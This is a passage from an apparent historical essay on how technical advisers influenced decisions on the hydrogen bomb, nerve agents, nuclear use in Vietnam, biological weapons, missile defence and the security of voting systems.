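A bomb with 100 times the energy would destroy about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy would destroy 100 times the area. Much of the extra energy is wasted on places that a smaller bomb would already have destroyed. The committee could not tell whether a Super would cost more or less than atomic bombs per square mile of damage.

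Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex. They held that a weapon with no upper limit on its power might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. If the Soviets built and used one, they argued, America's large stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparably effective reply. They also argued that the United States could set an example of limits on war by not building the weapon.

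Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex in stronger moral language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But their proposal was more cautious, because they wanted the American promise to depend on a Soviet one. They suggested inviting all nations to join a pledge, which they thought could work without inspectors because a test by another country would probably be detectable.

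### The case for building it

The Atomic Energy Commission was divided. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), a memorandum sent to Truman that November, set out the views of all five commissioners. The chairman, David Lilienthal, and two colleagues opposed the Super. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about international control and to build the bomb if that failed. By 25 November, Strauss was recommending in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that the work proceed at the highest priority, subject to the views of the Defense and State Departments.

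| Adviser | Build the Super? | What to do about the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Committee majority (6) | Never | Set an example; rely on atomic bombs |
| Committee minority (2) | No, if the Soviets also abstain | Invite a joint pledge |
| Lilienthal and Pike | Not at this time | Announce the decision publicly |
| Smyth | Not at this time | Offer new talks; review the decision early if they fail |
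| Dean and Strauss, early November | Yes, if talks fail | Approach Moscow secretly first |

Strauss's main argument was that it would be unwise for the United States alone to give up a weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to possess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb when the United States did not. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb during the war, lobbied hard for it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, argued for it in what he called easily his longest letter to Truman.

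The technical uncertainty gave the opponents only limited help. The commissioners agreed that the Soviets could probably develop the bomb in about the same time as the Americans. Because the physics was the same in both countries, a better than even chance of success meant a similar chance of a Soviet monopoly if the United States abstained and the Soviets pressed on. An official who shared the Joint Chiefs' view of a monopoly would find that alarming. The advisers' best reply was that atomic bombs would be enough to deter an attack. The commission's own estimate gave this some support, suggesting that by 1956 a Super programme might not greatly increase the total area the United States could destroy.

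Uncertainty about whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible even became a reason to start work on one. The Joint Chiefs saw an "imperative necessity" to settle the question, and the General Advisory Committee had explained that nobody could do so without building and testing a bomb.

On 31 January 1950 Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defence Secretary Louis Johnson brought Truman their recommendation. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. By one later account, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and, when told that they could, said there was no choice. In his letter to Lilienthal (1950) that day, Truman directed the commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. He announced the work publicly but ordered officials to release nothing more about it without his approval.

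The scientists' advice probably accounts for some of the nearly four months between Strauss's first memo and the decision, but it had no other visible effect. Truman knew about the objections this time, as he apparently had not in 1945, and Oppenheimer had a formal position from which to make them. In *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from the atomic scientists' failures that the only reliable way to affect a decision is to be the person who makes it. That goes too far, since Peurifoy's campaign eventually helped get the SRAM-A off alert. But the Super shows that access and expertise are not enough when the decision-maker fears a rival more than the weapon.

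### When the technical doubt disappeared

The advisers were right to doubt the design they had examined. Calculations during 1950 showed that it would need far more tritium than its supporters had hoped and would probably fail to burn even with that much. In early 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses the fusion fuel before it ignites. Physicists quickly saw that this approach would probably work.

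Oppenheimer stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb programme. Milestone Documents, in its introduction to the *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, attributes this largely to his belief that the Soviets would inevitably make one. Oppenheimer put more weight on the design. At his 1954 security hearing, he testified that the 1949 programme had made so little technical sense that one could also argue against wanting the bomb at all. He said the 1951 version was "technically so sweet" that one could no longer argue this, leaving only questions about what to do with the weapon once the country had it.

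Oppenheimer's change of position is hard to reconcile with the majority annex, in which he had joined in calling the dangers to mankind far greater than any military advantage. A better design made those dangers more likely, so by that reasoning he should have opposed the bomb more strongly. Either his position had rested more on technical doubts than the annex indicated, or he thought that Truman had already settled the moral question and that an adviser's job was now to help do the work well, and both may be true.

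On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded its first full-scale thermonuclear device, code-named Mike, on a Pacific atoll. It yielded about ten megatons, nearly 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Three years earlier, the committee had estimated a better than even chance of developing the weapon within five years. According to the *Official History of the USAEC*, Truman had Dean, by then the commission's chairman, tell President-elect Eisenhower about the test at once. The Soviets tested a comparable design in 1955.

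These dates do not prove that the advice was wrong. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, later defended it in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The United States had a large and growing stock of atomic bombs throughout, so a few years' delay might have been safe. However, the Soviet Union had not offered to abstain too, and three years of American abstention might only have given it a lead.

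### How long a feasibility objection lasts

An objection based on feasibility may no longer hold once the design improves, as an invented example shows. Suppose a weapon costs $1 billion to develop and a minister thinks a working one would be worth $1.5 billion. With a 50% chance of success, the programme is worth $750 million on average, so the minister rejects it. If a new design raises the chance to 90%, the average rises to $1.35 billion, and the minister approves. But a minister who believes a working weapon would do more harm than good has more reason to refuse after the new design.

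An expert who wants lasting restraint takes a risk by arguing first that a weapon will not work. The argument may persuade people who do not share the expert's moral views, but it gives them no reason to keep objecting once the engineering improves. It also applies only to designs that somebody has already thought of. The committee's doubts about the 1949 design were correct but became irrelevant within eighteen months.

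Moral objections still apply after engineers show that a weapon is feasible, but neither they nor the technical objections persuaded Truman in 1949. Doubts about feasibility can at least delay a decision to build. Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners who opposed the hydrogen bomb, pointed out that a decision against it would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. That is a good argument for waiting while the technology is doubtful, provided that the government uses the time, for example to pursue the negotiations Smyth wanted. The wait can also be much longer when an adversary can keep finding ways to defeat the technology, as with missile defence, than when engineers need to solve the problem only once.

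## Government studies that were followed by restraint

Truman's scientific advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb, and he went ahead with it. Other leaders heard technical arguments against a weapon and then held back. Germany never used its nerve agents in the Second World War. The United States used no nuclear weapons in Vietnam, gave up biological weapons in 1969 and agreed in 1972 to limit its missile defences. Expert advice that came before restraint could have caused it, but the timing alone does not prove that it did. Germany, for example, had not used nerve agents before Hitler's briefing on them either.

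### The briefing on tabun

In the 1930s, the German chemical company IG Farben developed tabun, a nerve agent that can kill within minutes. No other country had anything like it at the time. On 15 May 1943, a few months after the German defeat at Stalingrad, Hitler discussed gas warfare at his headquarters in East Prussia. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, brought Otto Ambros, an IG Farben chemist who directed a government committee on chemical weapons.

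Ambros described the meeting later, when he was a defendant before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. He said he had shown Hitler a table of what the General Staff wanted, what Germany was producing and what it had in stock. For most gases, Germany had met less than half of the requirement. Hitler was disappointed and asked what the other side was doing. Ambros said that some other countries could probably make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler replied that Germany at least had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros answered that he had "justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad", and that it had appeared in print as early as 1902. He added that if Germany used its special gases, other countries could soon copy them and make far more.

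The Allies did not have tabun. HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* reports that the chemist Frank Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of it. IG Farben had patented it secretly. Dinan thinks Ambros must have known this and deliberately misled Hitler, and that Speer brought him along to do so.

The secret patent is fairly good evidence that Ambros lied, since a board member would probably have known that foreigners could not read it. But at his trial he had a strong motive to admit to the lie, because having deceived Hitler to prevent gas warfare would have helped his defense. He instead told the judges that he had given objective advice as a technical expert, so an honest mistake is at least as likely as a lie.

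The evidence that the briefing changed Hitler's mind is weak, whether or not Ambros was lying. It comes mainly from Ambros, whom the Nuernberg Military Tribunal sentenced to eight years in prison over IG Farben's use of slave labour, and from Speer's memoirs. Both men had reputations to repair. One opinion in the tribunal's record says only that Ambros "may be credited with having participated" in dissuading Hitler.

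Ambros's own testimony also makes his influence look smaller. Asked whether Hitler had seemed to want to use gas, he said no, but said that people around Hitler did. He later named Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, according to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. If he was right, there was no decision for him to reverse. Participants at the meeting also discussed an army plan to expand tabun production. The plan was to go ahead, and officials withdrew it only some months later. Hitler had evidently not concluded that tabun was useless, though he may have wanted it only for retaliation.

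Germany had other reasons to hold back. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Military Conflict* lists several, including Hitler's injury in a gas attack in 1918. Hermann Göring said after the war that the army depended on horses for transport and had no gas mask that fit them. Most importantly, the Allies could have retaliated with mustard gas and phosgene, and by 1943 their bombers were reaching German cities. Hitler could fear this without believing that the Allies had tabun. Ambros's false claim may have added to that fear, but Germany would probably have held back even if he had not made it.

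### The JASON study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam

JASON was a group of academic scientists who spent their summers advising the Pentagon. In the spring of 1966, some of its members were at a party where a senior officer proposed using a nuclear weapon every so often to keep the enemy guessing. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled in *What is JASON?* (2003) that he couldn't tell whether the officer was joking. In an interview for Web of Stories, Dyson identified the officer as Maxwell Taylor, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs who was advising President Johnson. Taylor was probably joking, since *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* (Tannenwald, 2003) describes him as more doubtful than other commanders that the United States would need nuclear weapons in Asia.

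In case he was serious, Dyson studied the question that summer with the chemist Robert Gomer and the physicists Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) considered only military targets in the war zone and left out moral judgements. The four spent three person-months on the work and ran no wargames of their own. They went through the possible targets one at a time and checked their conclusions against existing military studies.

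Nuclear weapons would easily have destroyed bridges, airfields and missile sites. Troops were a much harder target because they moved in small groups under forest cover. The Americans could rarely find them, and more firepower would not have helped with that. In one Army exercise, a reconnaissance aircraft flew eight sorties over practice targets, such as a tank company and an artillery battery, without spotting any of them.

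Some officers hoped that nuclear weapons could close the supply routes from North Vietnam by flattening the forest across them. Dyson and colleagues objected that "a tree can only be blown down once". They guessed that one man could clear about ten feet of trail a day, in which case 50,000 men could reopen a substantial part of the network within a month or two. The fallen trunks would then protect them from further strikes. Radioactive fallout could not close the routes either, because a barrier strong enough to stop people from walking across it would have killed civilians up to 200 miles away.

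The scientists based their estimate of how many nuclear weapons a long campaign would need on the existing bombing of North Vietnam, which had taken roughly 29,000 attack sorties in a year. A RAND study had found that one nuclear weapon was worth about 12 ordinary sorties, so the equivalent would be about 2,400 weapons. Because that year had included a 37-day pause, they estimated that a full campaign would need about 3,000 weapons a year. Even under such a campaign, the Viet Cong could have carried supplies on foot and by bicycle.

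Earlier wargames had made nuclear weapons look far more effective than this. Dyson and colleagues compared two games at RAND with games at the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC), which worked for the Army:

| Wargame | Nuclear weapons used | Enemy losses | Losses per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Vietnam | 34 | 33,000 | about 970 |
| RAND, Laos and Thailand | 208 | 140,000 | about 670 |
| RAC | several hundred needed to win | – | about 100 |

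In RAND's war games, the players had marched 310,000 enemy troops through mountain passes within a few days, while RAC's players had let the enemy react intelligently. The scientists concluded that RAND's figures were probably too high by a factor of ten. Even RAC's games covered only days of simulated time, because each day took so long to play out. The scientists expected that over several years the enemy would retreat into the forest and the war would reach a stalemate.

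Retaliation was a greater danger. American forces in South Vietnam were concentrated in 14 bases with about 70 separate target areas. If the Soviet Union gave the Viet Cong nuclear weapons, a coordinated attack that landed about 100 ten-kiloton weapons on those areas would "essentially" annihilate American fighting power in the country. The scientists raised the number to 150 to allow for half of the weapons being captured, failing or hitting the same target twice. That was a small part of the Soviet stockpile, but China could have supplied only enough for sporadic attacks.

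This part of the argument depended on a Soviet decision that nobody could predict. Dyson and colleagues conceded that fear of a general war might deter Moscow from responding. They also found that shelters could protect much of the American force for about a tenth of what the bases had already cost. But building the shelters would have taken time and warned the enemy that nuclear weapons were coming.

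### Whether the JASON study changed anything

Two of the authors later explained their motives in commentaries that were both called *What is JASON?* Gomer wrote that the group wanted to show that using nuclear weapons would be immoral folly, but knew that such arguments would do little to persuade the people in power. Weinberg insisted that the analysis was honest, but admitted that the conclusions were much what the group had expected from the start and that he would not have taken part otherwise. An official who knew this would have had good reason to trust the conclusions less. But the reasoning relied largely on the military's own exercises and war games, so a sceptical general could have checked it.

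Neither Dyson nor Weinberg thought they could show that their study had any influence. Dyson remembered no official reaction, and Weinberg never learned whether anyone had seriously proposed using nuclear weapons.

The best evidence that the study had influence is Seymour Deitchman's recollection in *An Insider's Account*. Deitchman, a defence analyst who worked with JASON that summer, remembered "lots of such loose talk" about nuclear weapons before the study and none when he returned to the Pentagon that autumn. He inferred that McNamara, the defence secretary, had read the results and stopped it. Deitchman also attended the meeting where McNamara discussed the summer's work with the scientists. McNamara said he had already read the report and asked mainly about another JASON proposal, a barrier of electronic sensors across the supply routes. Deitchman could not remember whether nuclear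 weapons came up, and he warned that nearly 40 years had passed.

In early 1968, while North Vietnamese forces were besieging an American base at Khe Sanh, General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked his commanders whether nuclear weapons might help. Milonopoulos (2018), in *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons*, found that a secret group in Okinawa was already working on a plan, code-named Fracture Jaw. The commander in the Pacific ordered the work to stop on 12 February, after rumours reached the press and Johnson reacted furiously. Milonopoulos concludes that the JASON report and an equally pessimistic CIA memorandum from 1966 had done little to discourage the planners.

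Johnson's advisers were reluctant to use nuclear weapons long before the study. Tannenwald reports that in November 1964 McNamara said he could not imagine a case in which they would consider using them. George Ball, who had cited the SIGMA II-64 wargame in arguing against bombing, had written a long memorandum that October warning about nuclear escalation. Military leaders mainly considered using nuclear weapons in a major ground war with China, which never came. McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser, later recalled that fear of a reply with Soviet or Chinese warheads had counted for "very little, if at all". If his memory was accurate, the most alarming argument in the JASON report was not the reason for the government's restraint. Tannenwald gives more weight to fear of a wider war and to a growing taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

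The report probably made very little difference to whether the United States used nuclear weapons in Vietnam. It described its own conclusion as confirming a "generally held opinion". If JASON did reduce the pressure to use them, it may have been through its other project, the barrier. Deitchman thought that the barrier's sensors helped artillery crews find the besiegers at Khe Sanh, and that conventional firepower was effective enough that nuclear weapons would have added nothing. He had helped to design the barrier, so this too is a participant's view.

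### Biological weapons that worked

The JASON scientists argued that nuclear weapons would be of little use in Vietnam, whereas the case against biological weapons in 1969 depended partly on evidence that they would do great harm. In secret trials over the Pacific during the 1960s, American aircraft released disease agents upwind of barges carrying caged monkeys. In *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the programme published in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control expert Jonathan Tucker wrote that the trials had demonstrated the weapons' "mass killing power". Tucker and Mahan (2009) write in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the end of the decade.

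Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government on arms control, has often described a visit in 1963 to Fort Detrick, the main laboratory of the US biological weapons programme. An officer there told him that biological weapons would be much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was a reason for the United States not to develop them, because it could already destroy cities with nuclear weapons, which most other countries could not afford.

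If a superpower can already destroy 100 cities with nuclear weapons, a cheap new weapon that can destroy at most ten more hardly changes what it can threaten. But a poor country that could previously destroy none could use the same weapon to threaten the superpower for the first time. The better the weapon performs in trials, the more the superpower has to lose if it spreads. The argument therefore depended on the trials succeeding, because a weapon that didn't work would not be dangerous if other countries acquired it.

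The argument also depends on American restraint slowing the spread of biological weapons. A sceptic could reply that other countries would discover the same techniques anyway, and that the United States would have given up a weapon for nothing. Meselson's side could answer that researchers at Fort Detrick were solving problems that a poorer country might not solve alone, and that American interest in the weapons made them look valuable to other countries.

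When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, Congress was pressing for a review of chemical and biological weapons. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered one on 28 May, the first thorough review in more than 15 years. Papers came from the Joint Chiefs, the State Department, the Pentagon's systems analysts and a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of biological weapons, while the panel recommended giving them up. Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard and sent papers of his own. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists one from that September on the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons that the United States had not ratified.

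On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons completely and limited future research to defence. He also promised that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals. He explained that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Tucker thinks the government was also trying to persuade other countries that the weapons had little military use, a claim its own trials had shown to be misleading. The two explanations are compatible, because a trial with monkeys on barges can show that a cloud of germs infects animals downwind but not where an epidemic would stop.

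Nixon had several other reasons to act. Protesters at home and abroad were attacking the use of herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 a nerve agent had killed thousands of sheep near an Army testing ground in Utah. Nerve agents are chemical weapons, but the public made little distinction between chemical and biological weapons. The United States also had little to lose by giving up biological weapons. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so it did not need germs as a deterrent.

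Without the scientists' advice, Nixon would probably still have made some concession. Public anger alone might have led him to keep the stockpile and promise only not to use biological weapons first, as he did with chemical weapons. The advice probably mattered most in persuading him to go further, because it gave the government a security reason to destroy weapons that worked.

Meselson's influence is easier to see in the smaller decision to give up toxin weapons, which use poisons made by living things. The November announcement left it unclear whether the ban covered them. Meselson circulated a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?" in January 1970, and Nixon gave up toxin weapons in February. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits that decision to Meselson alone. That claim, from the introduction to an interview with him, is probably too strong, but the question was narrow,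 few other people were lobbying on it, and the decision followed within weeks.

The United States destroyed its stockpile in the early 1970s, and its renunciation has lasted more than half a century. The renunciation also made possible the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson considered that explanation plausible until he led an investigation there in the 1990s and traced the deaths to a cloud from the plant. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

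If Nixon's renunciation was meant to convince other countries that biological weapons were worthless, it failed with the Soviet Union, and Iraq later started its own programme. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were lying and secretly continuing their own programme. Nixon was relying on nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so his decision did not depend on Soviet good faith and was easier to keep than one that would have left the United States unable to retaliate.

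### Why decoys favour the attacker

Scientists made almost the reverse argument about missile defence. They told presidents that the Soviets could defeat it cheaply and that building it would provoke them to do so.

An anti-ballistic missile system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptors at them. In the 1960s the interceptors carried nuclear warheads. An attacker can respond with decoys, such as light balloons shaped like warheads. In space there is no air to slow the balloons, so they travel alongside the real warheads. An attacker can also overwhelm the defence by sending more warheads than the defender has interceptors.

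Suppose that a defender has 100 interceptors, that each destroys its target 80% of the time, and that the radar cannot tell a decoy from a warhead. On average, the results would be:

| Attack | Interceptors per object | Warheads stopped | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 warheads, no decoys | 10 | 10 | almost 0 |
| 10 warheads, 90 decoys | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 warheads, 190 decoys | 1 for every 2 objects | 4 | 6 |
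| 200 warheads, no decoys | 1 for every 2 objects | 80 | 120 |

In the second row, the chance of stopping all ten warheads is about 11% (0.8 to the power of 10). If the attacker adds another 100 decoys, the defender needs another 100 interceptors to reduce the loss from six cities back to two. A balloon costs far less than an interceptor, so the attacker can usually afford to keep adding decoys for longer than the defender can keep adding interceptors.

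The argument's weak point is its assumption about radar. When the objects re-enter the atmosphere, air resistance slows the balloons and reveals the warheads. By then the defender has only seconds to react and can protect only a small area, which is of little use to a large city but may be enough for an underground missile silo. The defender can also tolerate more failures at silos. A defence that let six out of ten warheads through would be a catastrophe for ten cities, but it would save four of ten silos, and their missiles could still retaliate.

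### From Johnson's advisers to the Senate

In January 1967 the Joint Chiefs and senior members of Congress were pressing Johnson to build a nationwide missile defence. The Soviets had started building a missile defence around Moscow. McNamara opposed the idea and brought the government's present and former chief science advisers to the White House, including George Kistiakowsky, who had advised Eisenhower, and Herbert York, who had been the Pentagon's first director of research. Johnson asked them whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should deploy it. York later wrote that they all said no.

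Johnson delayed and tried diplomacy first. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, McNamara told the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that defences would only make each side build more offensive missiles. Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not. In September McNamara argued in a speech against a defence aimed at the Soviet Union. He then announced that the United States would build a smaller system, called Sentinel, against China.

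The technical case against missile defence was less clear for China, which had no long-range missiles yet and might have struggled to build good decoys. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, two physicists who had advised the government on missile defence, argued in Scientific American in March 1968 that even China could build simple decoys. An election was also approaching, and Republicans were accusing Johnson of leaving the country undefended. A small system against China let him answer them without openly rejecting his advisers' opinion. The advice probably helped to keep the system small but did not stop its deployment.

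Sentinel lost support when the Army began to acquire land for it. Several sites were close to large cities, and residents of the suburbs around Boston, Chicago and Seattle did not want nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. Local scientists explained the technical objections at residents' meetings. People who might have ignored an argument about decoys had a reason to listen because the interceptors were planned for their own neighbourhood.

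In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, the system whose warheads had worried Sandia's engineers, and gave it the main task of protecting missile silos. This addressed the residents' objections and weakened the decoy argument. Opponents now argued that the system's few large radars were easy targets, and that enough silos would survive an attack without a defence. Some of their calculations were unsound. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who supported Safeguard, accused the MIT scientist George Rathjens of errors that made the silos look safer than they were. A committee of the Operations Research Society of America largely sided with Wohlstetter in 1971, although critics said it had ignored mistakes by Safeguard's supporters.

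On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard. A tied amendment fails, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it, so work on Safeguard went ahead. Ten years earlier, senators rarely challenged a president over a major weapon, and almost none would have done so on technical grounds. The scientists had helped to change that, along with the suburban protests and the unpopularity of the Vietnam War.

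### The treaty and its end

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. The United States finished its site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months, after Congress concluded it was not worth the running costs.

The treaty put into law much of what the advisers had recommended in 1967, and Soviet officials had by then accepted the reasoning that Kosygin had rejected. Scientists from both countries had discussed that reasoning at private meetings for years. The Soviets also wanted limits for a more practical reason, which was their fear that the United States would use its technology to win a race to build defences. Nixon and Kissinger maintained that they would never have signed if the Senate had stopped Safeguard,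 since the United States would then have had nothing to trade. If that is correct, the scientists' defeat in 1969 helped bring about the limits they wanted. But the close vote also showed Nixon that Congress was unlikely to pay for a nationwide system, so he gave up little by signing.

The American armed forces gave the saturation argument its best practical support when they began putting several warheads on each missile in 1970 to get past the defences around Moscow. The Soviets did the same. The treaty did not reverse this, so each side added thousands of warheads in response to defences that hardly existed.

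The limits lasted for thirty years. In the late 1990s the American government became more worried about a small attack from North Korea than a massive one from Russia, and planned a new system with interceptors that destroy warheads by colliding with them. Two of its first three interception attempts failed, and in September 2000 President Bill Clinton put off the decision to deploy it, saying he did not yet have enough confidence in the technology. His successor, George W. Bush, announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, which it did in June 2002. Scientists were still warning that even North Korea could use decoys. Bush still deployed the first interceptors in 2004, before tests had shown that they could reliably pick out a warhead, because he wanted some protection soon and expected to improve it later.

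The system grew to 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a Russian attack. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a much larger defence, later named Golden Dome, that would also defend against Russia and China. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which could hit a missile before it releases its decoys. But each orbiting interceptor would spend most of its time over the wrong part of the Earth, so the United States would need a great many of them for every missile it hoped to stop.

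## Staged attacks on voting systems before and after launch

Critics of missile defence had to argue from calculations, because nobody could stage a full Soviet attack to see how many warheads got through. Computer scientists, however, can attack a real voting system, or a copy of one, without harming anybody. If the attackers, whom security experts call a red team, break in, election officials must decide whether to use the system anyway, often with the election date already fixed. The US government faced a similar choice in 2026, after a demonstration against the AI model Claude Fable 5.

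Between 2004 and 2019, researchers reported serious weaknesses in six voting systems. Officials abandoned three of them, suspended a fourth until its makers revised it, and kept the other two in use.

### The Pentagon's internet voting project

Americans abroad often receive their ballots too late to post them back in time. In 2002 the Pentagon office that helps them vote, the Federal Voting Assistance Program, commissioned a system called SERVE (Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment). It would have let up to 100,000 people vote in 2004 from any Windows computer with an internet connection.

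The office asked ten outside experts to review SERVE's security and deliberately included well-known critics of electronic voting. Another reviewer, Thad Hall, told Government Executive (*Voted Down*, 2004) that the office had involved "people that we knew would say SERVE is a bad idea". In January 2004, before the full panel had finished, four of the critics published their own report calling for the project to end.

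*Analyzing Internet voting security* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004) sets out the four critics' case against SERVE. The worst weaknesses were in voters' own computers and the internet itself, so SERVE's designers could not fix them. A single attacker anywhere in the world might change tens of thousands of votes undetected.

The critics had reviewed the design but not attacked the system. According to the Department of Defense's *Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment*, the project's final report, a contractor was supposed to attack it later, but the project was cancelled first. Michael Shamos, a reviewer who supported internet voting, complained that the critics' table of attack probabilities was "all just guessing". Jefferson and colleagues themselves wrote that nobody could estimate the chance of a successful attack. Like Sandia's burned circuit boards, their analysis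 showed that a disaster was possible but not how likely it was.

The report very probably caused the cancellation. When it came out, the Pentagon said it was confident enough to go ahead, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon halts Internet voting for November*. Ten days after the story reached the press, Deputy Defence Secretary Paul Wolfowitz cancelled SERVE for the 2004 election. The government had spent $22 million and nearly finished the software. About half of the interested states had dropped out, and only about 400 voters had asked to hear when the system opened, but there is no sign that the Pentagon was planning to cancel SERVE for those reasons.

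It is less clear whether Wolfowitz thought the critics were right. In his memo, he said the Department of Defense could not ensure the legitimacy of the votes, but the department later wrote that the public dispute could have undermined confidence in the system. After the Florida recount of 2000, a well-publicised accusation could damage an election even if nobody tampered with a vote, so the same criticism might have failed if the four had made it only in private.

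*Defense Department axing Internet voting plans* (Garamone, 2004) reported that Wolfowitz would reconsider only if researchers could prove that the system would protect the votes. This put the burden of proof on SERVE's supporters, just as Drell's panel had recommended in 1990 that it fall on those who call a nuclear weapon safe. Congress kept its requirement for an electronic voting project, according to the Federal Voting Assistance Program's *Review of FVAP's Work Related to* (2015), and in *Internet Voting Revisited* (2006) the same four critics warned about another Pentagon voting system. But the Pentagon never used SERVE in an election, and Congress dropped the requirement in the defence act for 2015. The Pentagon then stopped pursuing the idea, according to the program's *Electronic Voting Demonstration Project Research*.

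### An open invitation in Washington, D.C.

In 2010, Washington, D.C., planned to let about 900 military and overseas voters return their ballots through a website. In *Making Reform a Reality* (2011), the District of Columbia Board of Elections and Ethics argued that post was too slow, while fax and email were insecure and did not keep votes secret. The board published the website's source code and invited anyone to attack it during a mock election. The board had designed the software so that it could remove any part that proved insecure and still use the rest.

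Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, took part in a staged attack on Washington, D.C.'s internet voting system with two doctoral students and a colleague. *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) describes how they gained almost complete control of the server within 48 hours, mainly through one small programming mistake. They changed every vote and found out how nearly everyone had voted. They also found the login details that the elections board had sent to real voters for the coming election.

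The team wanted to see whether officials would notice, so they made the confirmation page play their university's fight song. The officials took about 36 hours to respond, and found out only because somebody on a mailing list asked what the tune was. The board suspended the trial, at first citing "usability issues" (Schneier, *Hacking Trial Breaks D.C. Internet Voting System*). A few days later it announced that it would not accept ballots through the website that November.

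The board blamed the break-in partly on untested open-source components, on the release of the code, and on the attackers' wish to discredit online voting. Wolchok and colleagues replied that publishing the code made the test more realistic, because a determined attacker could steal it or bribe someone for it. A real attacker would also be at least as motivated as a professor who disliked online voting.

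The attack almost certainly changed the decision, because the website was due to open to real voters within days. But the decision only stopped voters from returning ballots through the website. They could still download ballots, as about 40 did, and return them by post, fax or email. Verified Voting, a group that campaigns for secure elections, welcomed the decision but warned that fax and email were risky too. Dropping the website therefore did less good than the attack suggested, since the board itself considered some of the alternatives insecure. In the June 2020 primary, when the pandemic disrupted the post, the board again let voters return ballots by email, according to *Vote by Email?* (Williams, 2020).

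Without Halderman's team, the board would probably have found nothing and opened the website, because the server's logs showed only a handful of simple attempts by other testers. Suppose an expert thinks a system has a 90% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a short public trial would find such a flaw, if it exists, 30% of the time. If the trial finds nothing, the expert should still put the chance of a flaw at about 86% (0.63/0.73). An official could easily mistake the same result for proof that the system is safe.

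### A televised demonstration in the Netherlands

By 2006 about 90% of Dutch voters used machines made by Nedap, according to Gonggrijp and Hengeveld's *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*. The machines recorded votes electronically and kept no paper copy. That summer Rop Gonggrijp, a computer expert, founded a group called "We Don't Trust Voting Computers", which obtained some of the machines.

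On 4 October, seven weeks before a general election, the group appeared on national television. Its members replaced a machine's memory chip in under five minutes and changed the result of a mock election, according to *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands*, a summary by NDI, an American organisation that supports democratic institutions. They made a machine play chess to show that it was an ordinary computer that would run any program. The group also found that a nearby receiver could pick up radio signals from the machine's display that revealed how somebody was voting.

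The Dutch government kept the Nedap machines and fixed what it could. Jacobs and Pieters (2009), in *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, report that the responsible minister replaced the chips with ones that nobody could reprogram, sealed the machines and asked the intelligence service to study the radio signals. The service found that the signals from a different machine, made by Sdu, revealed much more. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended the Sdu machines, which affected about 10% of voters, including those in Amsterdam. Most of the country still voted on Nedap machines that November.

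The ministry argued that small-scale fraud would hardly matter under proportional representation. The argument had some merit, because a seat in parliament took roughly 65,000 votes. If each altered machine moved 200 votes, an attacker would need to alter more than 300 machines to move one seat. But the group had also found poor security where councils stored the machines, and an insider with access to a warehouse could have altered many at once.

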